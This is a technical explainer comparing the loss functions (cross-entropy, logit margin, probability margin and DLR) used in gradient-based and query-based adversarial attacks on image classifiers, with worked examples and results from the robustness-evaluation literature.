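# The loss function in gradient-based adversarial attacks: cross-entropy, logit margin and probability margin compared

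## White-box attacks and the three losses

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit, which is also the class with the highest probability. Suppose a picture has logits 3, 2, 1.8 and −1 for four classes, and the first class is correct. The exponentials are about 20.09, 7.39, 6.05 and 0.37, and they sum to about 33.89. The probabilities are therefore about 0.593, 0.218, 0.179 and 0.011, and the classifier labels the picture correctly.

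An adversarial attack changes an image slightly until the classifier gets it wrong. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its architecture and all its parameters, and can therefore calculate how a small change in any pixel affects any function of the outputs. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, compare this attacker to an insider. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call full access a realistic assumption because someone with black-box access can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting images against the original.

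The attacker also has a perturbation budget, usually a limit on how much any single pixel may change. Researchers choose the limit so that the correct label stays the same everywhere within the budget. An attacker who could change every pixel by more than half its range could turn any picture into a uniform grey square, leaving nothing to classify. The usual limit for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, it is 4/255.

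An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong answer chosen in advance. An attacker who only wants an error can also run a targeted attack for each of several wrong classes and keep any that succeed.

### Why the attacker needs a loss

The attacker wants the model to err, but a function that is 1 when the model errs and 0 otherwise gives almost no guidance on how to make that happen. In the four-class example, suppose that slightly brightening one pixel lowers the true class's logit from 3 to 2.99. This is progress, but the model's answer has not changed, so the function stays at 0. Its gradient (the list of its rates of change, one per pixel) is zero nearly everywhere, so an attacker who followed it would never change the original image.

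The attacker instead maximises a substitute, the attack loss, in the hope of causing an error. This loss is a function of the model's outputs that changes smoothly enough to have a useful gradient and should be high where the model errs. The model and the budget do not determine which function to use, and there are several reasonable candidates.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to increase the loss is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) popularised in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It is called descent because optimisers usually minimise a loss, but the attack maximises it. It runs as follows.

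1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the current image through the model and compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Add a fixed amount α to each pixel whose gradient is positive, and subtract α from each pixel whose gradient is negative.
4. Clip any pixel that has left the budget back to the edge of it, and keep all pixels within the valid range of brightness.
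5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with L for the loss, y for the correct label and Π for the clipping:

x_new = Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and a step of 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale. If a pixel starts at 100 and its gradient stays positive, it moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays there. If the gradient later turns negative, the pixel's value decreases again.

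Step 3, the sign step, discards the size of each pixel's gradient, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient. Mądry and colleagues give the practical reason that this makes the step size easier to choose. There is also a geometric reason. Each pixel has its own allowance, so if the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the best move would be to push each one to the edge of its allowance in whichever direction helps, however little it helps. Because only the sign matters, multiplying a loss by ten does not change the step, and plain PGD follows different paths for two losses only where their gradients have different signs at some pixel (or where one of the gradients is exactly zero).

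The loss has more than one local maximum, so where PGD ends up depends on where it starts. Attackers therefore run it several times from different random points and count the attack on an image as successful if any run fools the model. Mądry and colleagues trained a model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD. The model still classified 93.2% of the digits correctly when PGD had one start, and 90.4% when it had twenty.

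They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of a handful of images, and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much better maxima than PGD, and described PGD as a "universal" adversary among such attacks. But those experiments used cross-entropy as the loss, and a search that maximises one loss well can still miss errors that maximising another would find. Three years later Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, named PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy as two reasons it can fail badly.

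Auto-PGD (APGD) addresses the step-size problem. It starts with a step of twice the budget and carries over part of the previous move as momentum. At scheduled checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size did not change at the previous checkpoint. After each halving it resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. The loss therefore affects APGD in more ways than plain PGD, since its values also set the step size and determine where the search resumes.

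### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

The usual measure of an attack's result is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Defenders want to know the share that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that this true figure is in general intractable to compute, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Attacks give only an upper bound on it. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, because the attack may have missed an adversarial example within the budget. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no allowed change can alter the model's answer, but this bound is often far below the true figure.

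To get the upper bound down without hand-tuning an attack for every model, Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD on cross-entropy.
- APGD on a targeted form of a rescaled logit margin, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that searches at random and uses no gradients.

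An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

AutoAttack is the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models. The leaderboard excludes models that have zero gradients, give randomised outputs or solve an optimisation problem for every input, because these features usually hamper gradient attacks without making the model much more robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 robust models on the leaderboard, in four tracks. The 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 track, with the 8/255 budget, have an average robust accuracy of 53.44%, and the best reaches 75.28%. The latter figure is an upper bound, since a different attack may lower it. RobustBench keeps a separate column for cases in which another attack does better than AutoAttack. In an early snapshot of the leaderboard, the top model had a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% in that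 column.

### The three losses

Papers differ on signs. Yu and colleagues, for instance, have the attacker minimise the negative of cross-entropy, which comes to the same thing as maximising cross-entropy. With every sign set so that the attacker maximises, and with y for the true class and w for the top wrong class (the wrong class that currently has the highest logit), the definitions and their values in the four-class example are these:

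| Loss | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (CE) | −log p_y | −log 0.593 = 0.523 |
| Logit margin | z_w − z_y | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Probability margin | p_w − p_y | 0.218 − 0.593 = −0.375 |

Cross-entropy is the function that most classifiers minimise during training. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class, so it is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The logits of the other classes affect it only through the denominator of the softmax.

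The logit margin is the highest raw score among the wrong classes minus the raw score of the true class. It is negative when the model classifies the input correctly and positive when it doesn't. In the example, the third and fourth classes have no effect on it unless one of them overtakes the second. It is also called the margin loss, the maximum-margin loss or the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner.

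The probability margin is the same lead after the softmax. It equals the difference e^(z_w) − e^(z_y) divided by the sum of all four exponentials. Because that sum is positive and the exponential function always increases, the probability and logit margins have the same sign and agree on whether the model has erred. They differ in size and in how they change from one image to the next. The logit margin can take any value, whereas the probability margin stays between −1 and 1 and depends on all four logits.

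The difference of logits ratio (DLR), a common variant of the logit margin, divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. In the example that gap is 3 − 1.8 = 1.2, so the DLR is −1/1.2, or about −0.833. Multiplying all the model's logits by ten would change the logit margin from −1 to −10 but leave the DLR unchanged. The DLR is the rescaled margin in AutoAttack.

### Who proposed which loss

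Cross-entropy was the first of the three losses to be used, by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 in one of the earliest attacks on neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in 2014 in the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, using the full perturbation budget, in the direction of the gradient's sign. Mądry and colleagues kept it as the default for PGD in 2017.

The logit margin dates from a paper that Carlini and Wagner posted in 2016 and published in 2017. They tried seven candidate losses for targeted attacks and chose this one. Croce and Hein added the DLR loss in 2020.

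Carlini and Wagner included a targeted probability margin, cut off at zero once the attack succeeds, among their seven candidate losses, but chose a different one. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, built their attack, GAMA, on an untargeted margin "in probability space", with an extra term that fades out as the attack proceeds. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, then made the same margin the core of their Probability Margin Attack, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. They present the loss as novel and do not cite GAMA, although the formula is the same in both papers. Their paper adds a direct comparison with the other losses on much newer models.

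### Why the choice matters

Every error an attack finds is a real error of the model, but the attack can miss others. Each missed error counts as a success for the defence, so a weak loss makes the defence look more robust than it is.

The choice of loss can greatly change a model's measured robustness. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 model that Pang and colleagues had published as a defence in 2020. Before any attack, it classified 93.52% of the test images correctly. They ran PGD with momentum, a budget of 8/255, 100 steps and five restarts, and changed only the loss. Robust accuracy was 85.72% with cross-entropy and 0.53% with the logit margin. A tester who had run only the cross-entropy attack would have concluded that the model was highly robust, but AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy to zero. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4%.

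That is an extreme case, but over-optimistic figures were common. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one of 49 models, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. The loss does not explain all of these drops, since AutoAttack also differs from the developers' tests in its step sizes, restarts and mix of methods. Smaller errors also matter when models are close together. In the early RobustBench snapshot, the top two models on CIFAR-10 were 0.7 points apart.

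Cross-entropy is sometimes the stronger choice. On the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained (trained on attacked images), the same PGD settings left 44.81% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 45.77% with the logit margin.

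## Does a higher loss mean a misclassified image?

With either margin as the loss, every misclassified version of an image has a higher loss than every correctly classified version, so an attacker who finds the highest loss within the budget will find an error whenever one exists. Cross-entropy has this property only when there are two classes.

### What the value of each loss reveals

The logit margin and the probability margin are positive exactly when the classifier misclassifies the image. So is the DLR, because its denominator is positive. When any of these losses is zero, the true class ties with the top wrong class. *MMA Training* (2018) identifies the inputs where the logit margin is zero as the decision boundary of the true class.

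The size of a margin is less informative than its sign. An attacker cannot tell from a logit margin of −1 how far the pixels have to move, since that depends on how fast the logits change as the pixels do. *MMA Training* reserves the word "margin" on its own for a different quantity, the size of the smallest input change that causes an error.

Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability, p_y. If p_y is above 1/2, the image is classified correctly, because the wrong classes have less than 1/2 between them. If p_y is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the image is misclassified, because the K − 1 wrong classes have more than (K − 1)/K between them and at least one must have more than 1/K. Between 1/K and 1/2, the result depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. The image is classified correctly if that probability is spread evenly over the wrong classes,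 and misclassified if it all goes to one of them.

With two classes, 1/K and 1/2 are equal, and cross-entropy indicates misclassification as reliably as the margins do. The undecided range runs from 0.1 to 0.5 with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and from 0.001 to 0.5 with the thousand classes of ImageNet. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) derive the same limits for the loss. A correct output always has a cross-entropy below log K, and a wrong output has one of at least log 2 (about 0.69). Since log 1000 is about 6.91, an ImageNet image with a cross-entropy between 0.69 and 6.91 may be classified correctly or incorrectly.

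In one possible output of a ten-class model, the "spread" output, the true class has a probability of 0.11 and the other nine classes share the rest evenly. In another, the "two-way" output, the true class has a probability of 0.45 and a single wrong class has 0.55.

| | Spread output | Two-way output |
|---|---|---|
| True class's probability | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Top wrong class's probability | 0.099 | 0.55 |
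| Classifier's answer | correct | wrong |
| Cross-entropy | 2.207 | 0.799 |
| Logit margin | −0.106 | 0.201 |
| Probability margin | −0.011 | 0.100 |

The logit margins follow from the probabilities because the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. An attacker who chose between these outputs by cross-entropy would take the correctly classified one, because its loss is much higher.

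The spread output is still very close to an error. Its true class leads by about one percentage point, and an error would be certain if p_y fell below 0.1. The misranking therefore hurts the attacker only if the budget runs out before the attack causes an error. Even then, an attacker who checks the model's answer at every step may have found a misclassified image earlier and can keep it.

The margins lose this advantage when they are averaged over many images. Suppose one model classifies 100 attacked images correctly, each with a logit margin of −0.1. Another classifies half of them correctly with a margin of −10 and misclassifies the other half with a margin of 1. The average margins are −0.1 and −4.5, so the second model looks safer although it misclassifies half the images. Le and colleagues prove that only a rescaled error count avoids this problem. For the average loss to rank every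 pair of classifiers as the error rate does, the loss must be constant over all correct outputs for a given label and higher by a fixed amount for all wrong ones. The result holds with or without an attacker. A tester can use a margin to search for errors, but should then count the errors rather than average the margin.

### An example and a guarantee

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, built a general argument on the misranking. They compare two sets of class probabilities, with the true class listed first and ε standing for a small positive number:

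A = (1/K + ε, 1/K − ε, 1/K, …, 1/K)

B = (0.5 − ε, 0.5 + ε, 0, …, 0)

Output A is correct, but its cross-entropy is −log(1/K + ε), which grows without limit as K rises and ε shrinks. The cross-entropy of output B, which is wrong, stays close to 0.69. They conclude that an attacker who maximises cross-entropy "will always choose" A and miss the error. This is right for three or more classes if ε is small enough. With two classes, B has the higher loss, so the attacker picks B.

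The two outputs in the example are assumed, but an appendix to the paper gives a small classifier in which the choice arises. The input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the logits of the three classes are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The original input is (0, −1), which gives logits of 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the input up to 0.8 in straight-line distance.

- Cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0. The answer is still correct.
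- The logit margin is highest at two mirror-image points, one of which is about (0.566, −0.434). The logits there are 0.434, −0.566 and 0.566, so the third class wins.

The cross-entropy is about 0.970 at the correctly classified point and 0.920 at the misclassified one. Moving straight up shrinks the true class's lead over both wrong classes. Moving diagonally shrinks it less but raises one wrong class relative to the other, and an image is misclassified when even one wrong class overtakes the true class.

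This case depends on the shape of the budget. If each coordinate could change by up to 0.8 independently, like the pixels in the usual attacks on images, the attacker could change both by the full amount. The point with the highest cross-entropy would then also be misclassified.

In their Proposition 1, Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee for the margin. It concerns the largest value that the logit difference z_j − z_y reaches over all wrong classes j and all changes within the budget. If this maximum is positive, the change that attains it causes an error, because a wrong class then has a higher logit than the true class. If it is zero or negative, no allowed change causes an error, because no wrong class's logit ever exceeds the true class's. Ties count as correct here, whereas Le and colleagues count them as errors.

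The proposition holds for any classifier, including deep networks, whereas an earlier theorem of this kind covered only linear functions. The proposition means that the attacker loses nothing by replacing the error count with the margin. To avoid the kinks where one wrong class overtakes another, Robey and colleagues split the problem into K − 1 separate maximisations, one for each wrong class, and based an attack called BETA on them.

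The guarantee applies to the highest margin within the budget, which PGD may not find. A margin attack that gets stuck at a lower local maximum can miss an error, just as a cross-entropy attack can. The proposition also doesn't show that the margin is a better guide for a search that doesn't reach the maximum. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, PGD found slightly more errors with cross-entropy than with the logit margin, even though only the margin exactly determines whether an image is misclassified.

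It is also unclear how often an attacker faces a choice like A against B with real networks. Le and colleagues found real outputs that cross-entropy ranks the wrong way round. For pairs of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, they picked an unaltered test image that one model got right and the other got wrong, even though the model that got it wrong had the lower cross-entropy. But they selected the images for this property, and they compared two models on one image, whereas an attacker compares many versions of an image on one model. Their examples therefore don't show how often the conflict arises in an attack.

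### A test without gradients

Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, allows a cleaner comparison because it uses only the value of the loss. Torchattacks, a public library of attacks, implements the search for a pixel-limited change as follows.

1. Cover the image with random vertical stripes, each at the edge of the budget.
2. Pick a random square, shift its colours up or down, and clip the result back into the budget.
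3. Query the model. Keep the new image if its loss is better than that of the best image so far, or if the model misclassifies it.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink as the search goes on, and stop at the first error.

The loss serves only to decide which of two images is better. Multiplying it by a thousand would not alter a single decision, so vanishing gradients cannot explain a difference between two losses here. (Rounding could still make two nearly equal losses look identical.)

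Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, ran Square Attack on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and up to 15,000 queries per image. The attack succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy and 98.7% with the logit margin. The gap comes from a minority of hard images. On typical images the loss hardly mattered, since the median successful attack took 335 queries with cross-entropy and 366 with the margin.

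The comparison is small, as the paper describes a sample of 100 images with one random seed for each attack. A success rate of 98.7% is impossible with 100 images but fits 74 out of 75, and the paper's significance test on the margin runs has a sample of 74. The two losses may therefore have been tested on different sets of images. If so, the exact size of the gap means little. With a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack with cross-entropy succeeded on 81% of images for ResNet-50, but on 100% for each of the other four standard networks. All five have a thousand classes, and therefore the same wide undecided range, so a wide range evidently does not have to produce many failures.

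Another run in the same ablation helps explain why cross-entropy did worse than the margin on ResNet-50. Tariolle and Yger started the attack with ordinary cross-entropy, then picked the wrong class that was most probable at that point and had the attack raise its probability for the rest of the search. The success rate rose from 85.0% to 98.0%, almost the same as with the margin.

The locked loss also ranks some correct outputs above wrong ones. For example, it ranks a correct output with 0.45 for the chosen class and 0.55 for the true class above a wrong output with 0.2 for the chosen class and 0.1 for the true class. Yet it nearly closes the gap. Most of plain cross-entropy's deficit on this network therefore seems to come from not concentrating on one wrong class, and little from imperfect ranking itself. The two are related, because output A in Robey and colleagues' example scores so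 highly only because cross-entropy fully counts probability scattered over many classes.

If Tariolle and Yger's code has the same acceptance rule as Torchattacks, the attack also keeps any misclassified candidate, however low its cross-entropy. Cross-entropy could then hinder the attack only before it reaches the decision boundary, by favouring correctly classified images that don't lead to a misclassified one.

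The choice of wrong class also matters. When Tariolle and Yger fixed the attack on a random wrong class, the success rate fell to 53%, compared with 81% for plain cross-entropy. Fixing it from the start on the original image's highest-scoring wrong class gave 96%. The margin requires no separate choice, because it always uses the wrong class that currently scores highest.

The benefit of locking disappeared on two adversarially trained ImageNet models. Square Attack's success rates were between 56% and 70%, with no significant difference between plain and locked cross-entropy. On the defended ResNet-50, the attack either succeeded within 100 queries or failed entirely for most images, so a better direction could help in few cases. The test used only 50 images and could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but it suggests that the result from the undefended ResNet-50 may not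 apply to defended models, which are the usual subject of robustness tests.

### Why the defender may need a different loss

Adversarial training is usually a zero-sum game in which the attacker maximises a loss over changes to the image and the defender minimises the same loss over the model's parameters. Robey and colleagues argue that the two should optimise different functions. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the number of errors, because each error adds at least 1 to it. Lowering this bound limits the number of errors, but an attacker who raises it may not cause any more of them, as output A illustrates. They therefore have the attacker maximise the margin and the defender minimise cross-entropy.

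They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way, with ten attack steps per image, and compared it with a model from ordinary PGD training. At the best point in training, robust accuracy under APGD was 44.32% with the split objectives and 44.36% with the ordinary method. By the end of training, it was 44.12% with the split objectives and 42.62% with the ordinary method. The split avoided most of the decline that often occurs when adversarial training runs too long, but it did not make the model more robust at its peak. It also takes more computation, because the attacker has to run a separate search for every wrong class.

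Sriramanan and colleagues obtained a similarly modest benefit when they added a margin-based attack to TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. They used this attack in alternate training iterations and did not change the defender's loss. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.75% to 49.62% on a ResNet-18 and from 53.18% to 53.32% on a larger network.

Giving the margin to the defender as well had a much larger effect, and a bad one. Sriramanan and colleagues' own training method uses a single-step attack. Its loss, for attacker and defender alike, is cross-entropy plus a term for the distance between the model's probabilities on the original and the attacked image. In an ablation they replaced cross-entropy with the probability margin in both roles:

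| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy version | Margin version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original images | 80.49% | 23.22% |
| Robust accuracy, 100-step PGD | 53.08% | 15.64% |
| Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 47.30% | 10.98% |

Guessing would get 10% of unaltered images right, so a model that gets 23% right has barely learned the task, let alone become robust. The ablation changed both the attack and the training loss, so it can't show by itself which one caused the low accuracy. But the ResNet-18 that Sriramanan and colleagues trained with TRADES and the margin-based attack kept 81.32% accuracy on original images, which suggests that the training loss was the cause. They also conclude that minimising a margin is unsuitable for training deep networks. As an attack loss, however, the probability margin found more errors than cross-entropy in their tests.

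The probability margin goes flat where the model is confidently wrong, which is a likelier explanation for this failure than the argument about upper bounds. An attacker has already succeeded at that point and does not need the gradient, but training requires it to correct the mistake. The argument about upper bounds does not explain the failure because the probability margin plus 1 is never negative and is at least 1 for every misclassified image, so it is also an upper bound on the error count. Adding 1 does not change the gradient.

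## Which classes each loss pushes on

Two losses can agree on whether an image fools the model and still move its pixels in different directions. The chain rule splits the gradient that moves the pixels into a part that comes from the loss and a part that comes from the model:

∇ₓL = Σᵢ (∂L/∂zᵢ) · ∇ₓzᵢ

The second factor, ∇ₓzᵢ, is the direction in pixel space that raises the logit of class i fastest. It depends on the network and the image but not on the loss. The loss determines only the first factor, one weight per class. A positive weight pushes that class's logit up and a negative weight pushes it down. For a given ImageNet image, which may have 150,000 pixel values, the losses therefore differ only in these thousand weights.

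Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the differences between logits, so it leaves all the losses unchanged. The weights of each loss therefore sum to zero, which means the upward pushes balance the downward ones.

### Deriving the weights

Increasing a logit zᵢ raises that class's probability pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other probability pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ.

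Cross-entropy is −log p_y, so its derivative with respect to a logit is −1/p_y times the derivative of p_y. This gives −(1 − p_y) for the true class and pᵢ for any wrong class i. Increasing cross-entropy therefore pushes the true class's logit down and each wrong class's logit up in proportion to that wrong class's probability.

The logit margin is z_w − z_y, so its weights are −1 for the true class, 1 for the top wrong class and 0 for the others.

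For the probability margin, p_w − p_y, the softmax rule gives:

- −p_y(1 − p_y + p_w) for the true class
- p_w(1 + p_y − p_w) for the top wrong class
- pⱼ(p_y − p_w) for any other class j

In the running example, with logits 3, 2, 1.8 and −1, the weights are as follows.

| Loss | True class | Second class | Third class | Fourth class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.407 | 0.218 | 0.179 | 0.011 |
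| Logit margin | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability margin | −0.371 | 0.300 | 0.067 | 0.004 |

The overall size of a row does not affect a sign step, so the directions can be compared after dividing each row by the size of its true-class weight. Cross-entropy then gives the second class 0.535 of the upward push, the third 0.438 and the fourth 0.027. The probability margin gives them 0.809, 0.180 and 0.011, and the logit margin gives the entire push to the second class.

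These shares also determine which pixels an attack can change differently depending on the loss. If brightening a pixel brings every wrong class closer to the true class, the attack brightens it under all three losses. The direction can differ only if brightening the pixel brings one wrong class closer to the true class and moves another further away.

### The DLR pushes on a third class

The DLR divides the logit margin by a gap between logits, which changes the weights considerably. For a correctly classified image, this gap is B = z_y − z₃, the true class's logit minus the third-largest logit. The weights are −(z_w − z₃)/B² for the true class, 1/B for the top wrong class and −(z_y − z_w)/B² for the third-ranked class. In the example, B is 1.2 and the weights are −0.139, 0.833 and −0.694, with 0 for the remaining class. Most of the downward push therefore falls on the third-ranked class,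 even though its logit is already below the other two.

This follows from the property Croce and Hein wanted, that multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the loss unchanged. For such a loss, the weights must sum to zero, and so must the weights multiplied by their logits. Two non-zero weights can satisfy both conditions only when their logits are equal, so the DLR has to push on a third class whenever they differ. Croce and Hein describe the effect as a preference for points where the top wrong class is close to the true class and the third class is well below both.

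### The probability margin as a mixture

Xie and colleagues relate the losses through two identities, both of which contain log p_w, the log-probability of the most likely wrong class. Maximising this term is equivalent to a targeted cross-entropy attack on whichever wrong class is most likely at the time.

The first identity is that the logit margin equals cross-entropy plus log p_w. The proof takes one line, because the two softmax denominators cancel:

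−log p_y + log p_w = log(p_w / p_y) = z_w − z_y

In the example, 0.523 − 1.523 = −1. The same cancellation happens in the weights. The weights of log p_w are −0.593, 0.782, −0.179 and −0.011, so log p_w pushes the third and fourth classes down exactly as hard as cross-entropy pushes them up.

The second identity concerns gradients. The derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

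∇(p_w − p_y) = p_y · ∇CE + p_w · ∇log p_w

The logit margin adds these two gradients with equal weights, and the probability margin weights them by p_y and p_w. Using the first identity to replace ∇log p_w with the difference between the logit margin's gradient and cross-entropy's gives a more revealing form:

∇(probability margin) = (p_y − p_w) · ∇CE + p_w · ∇(logit margin)

While the model is still right, p_y is larger than p_w and both coefficients are positive, so the probability margin's direction lies between those of cross-entropy and the logit margin. When p_y and p_w are equal, the first coefficient is zero and the direction is the same as the logit margin's. Once the model is wrong, the first coefficient is negative, and the loss pushes down every wrong class except the leading one. The table shows this as the first two logits of the example trade places, with the weights again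 divided by the size of the true-class weight.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1.8, −1 (correct) | −1, 0.535, 0.438, 0.027 | −1, 0.809, 0.180, 0.011 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 1.8, −1 (tie) | −1, 0.655, 0.325, 0.020 | −1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 2, 3, 1.8, −1 (wrong) | −1, 0.758, 0.228, 0.014 | −1, 1.237, −0.223, −0.014 |

The last row matters little to an untargeted attack, which has already succeeded by then. The DLR does the opposite around the tie, pushing the third class down before the model misclassifies the input and up afterwards.

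How closely the probability margin resembles cross-entropy depends on how much probability the top wrong class holds. Suppose the true class has 0.5, the top wrong class has 0.05, and many other classes share the remaining 0.45. Cross-entropy gives the top wrong class 10% of the upward push, and the probability margin gives it 26%. The probability margin therefore still spreads most of the push over the other wrong classes, and it concentrates on the top one only as that class's probability approaches the true class's. The logit margin gives the top wrong class all of the upward push from the first step, however small its lead over the other wrong classes.

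### With two classes the losses coincide

With only two classes, all three losses put their whole upward push on the single wrong class. Cross-entropy's weights are (−p_w, p_w), the logit margin's are (−1, 1) and the probability margin's are (−2p_y·p_w, 2p_y·p_w). These are positive multiples of one another, so in exact arithmetic PGD with sign steps follows the same path with any of them. APGD does too, because it only checks whether the loss has risen, and all three losses rise and fall together. Any measured difference on a two-class model would have to come from rounding or from an attack that uses the size of the gradient. The DLR needs a third logit, so it has no two-class form.

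With more than two classes, the directions differ only to the extent that classes other than the top two have probability. If the top wrong class has 95% of the probability on wrong classes, cross-entropy gives it 95% of the upward push, so the direction is close to that of the logit margin.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, show that dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax can move cross-entropy between the extremes. At a temperature of 0.1, the second and third classes of the running example receive 88% and 12% of cross-entropy's upward push. At a temperature of 10, the three wrong classes receive 37%, 36% and 27%. As the temperature approaches zero, cross-entropy's direction approaches the logit margin's, provided no two wrong classes tie for the highest logit. As the temperature grows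 without limit, the push on the wrong classes becomes more equal. Larger logits have the same effect as a lower temperature, so the same cross-entropy attack concentrates its push on fewer classes for some models than for others.

### Spreading the effort or committing to one class

An untargeted attack needs only one wrong class to overtake the true class, so raising several at once looks wasteful. Zhang and colleagues make this argument geometrically. If an attacker could change the logits directly, the shortest path to the boundary between the true class and its nearest rival would lower the true class's logit and raise the rival's by the same amount. This is the logit margin's direction. In the running example, that path has a length of 0.707. The straight path to the boundary has a length of 0.792 in cross-entropy's initial direction and 0.718 in the probability margin's.

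But an attacker can change the logits only by changing pixels, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and some logits respond to the pixels much more than others. The class whose logit starts closest to the true class's may be one that no allowed change can bring level with it. Two imaginary models illustrate this. In each, only one pixel can change, the logits respond linearly to it, and they start at the values in the running example.

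| | Pixel fully darkened | Pixel fully brightened |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 3, 1.5, 3.3, −1 (wrong) | 3, 2.5, 0.3, −1 (correct) |
| Second model | 3, 0.95, 2.95, 2.5 (correct) | 3, 3.05, 0.65, −4.5 (wrong) |

In both models, an attack that starts from the original image darkens the pixel if it follows cross-entropy and brightens it if it follows either margin. In the first model, cross-entropy finds the error. Both margins push mainly on the second class because it starts with the highest logit of the wrong classes, but it cannot overtake the true class, whereas the third class can. In the second model, the margins find the error, while cross-entropy raises two wrong classes, neither of which overtakes the true class. The losses and the starting logits are the same in both models, so we cannot tell which loss finds more errors from the weights each loss gives the classes alone.

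The two failures have different causes. In the second model, the correctly classified end has a higher cross-entropy than the other end (0.988 against 0.764), which is the same misranking that Robey and colleagues described. In the first model, the logit margin is highest at the error, but the search starts on the wrong side of a local minimum and climbs away from the error. Starting from a random point would make either attack succeed a little under half the time.

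Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, analyse this kind of valley, which arises where the top wrong class changes. There the logit margin's weight moves all at once from one wrong class to another, and attacks that start on opposite sides climb towards different classes. In their example, only one of the two wrong classes can overtake the true class, and half of the random starts lead to it. Two random starts therefore find the error 75% of the time.

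Cross-entropy has no such jump, because its weights change smoothly with the probabilities. The probability margin has a smaller jump. If the second and third classes of the running example tie at 1.9, they receive 77% and 22% of its upward push, and these shares swap when the third class overtakes the second.

To avoid the trap, Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack runs a separate search for each wrong class, as the later BETA attack does. They drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes and gave the ordinary margin attack two random starts. It found an error for 96.16% of the inputs that had one. The rate was 92.39% when only one wrong class could get the highest logit and 100% when both could. MultiTargeted always succeeds on these models because the difference between two logits is linear, so the search can't get stuck at a local optimum.

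Gowal and colleagues prove this for any linear classifier, if the budget is a convex region and the attacker makes at least one run for each wrong class. The ordinary margin and cross-entropy lack this guarantee. Even on a linear model, both can have separate local maxima at different edges of the budget, although cross-entropy is smooth. The proof does not cover deep networks, which are not linear, and for non-convex regions Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which the ordinary margin does better than one run per class. They also report that cross-entropy and the margin tend to perform equally well on most models, with the margin slightly ahead on some.

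*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection to the ordinary margin, that it considers only one wrong class at each step and the classes it ignores may lead to further errors. In the paper's 20-step test on CIFAR-10, attacking the wrong classes separately raised the success rate from 49.13% to 51.36%, but it also used more computation, with nine searches per image instead of one.

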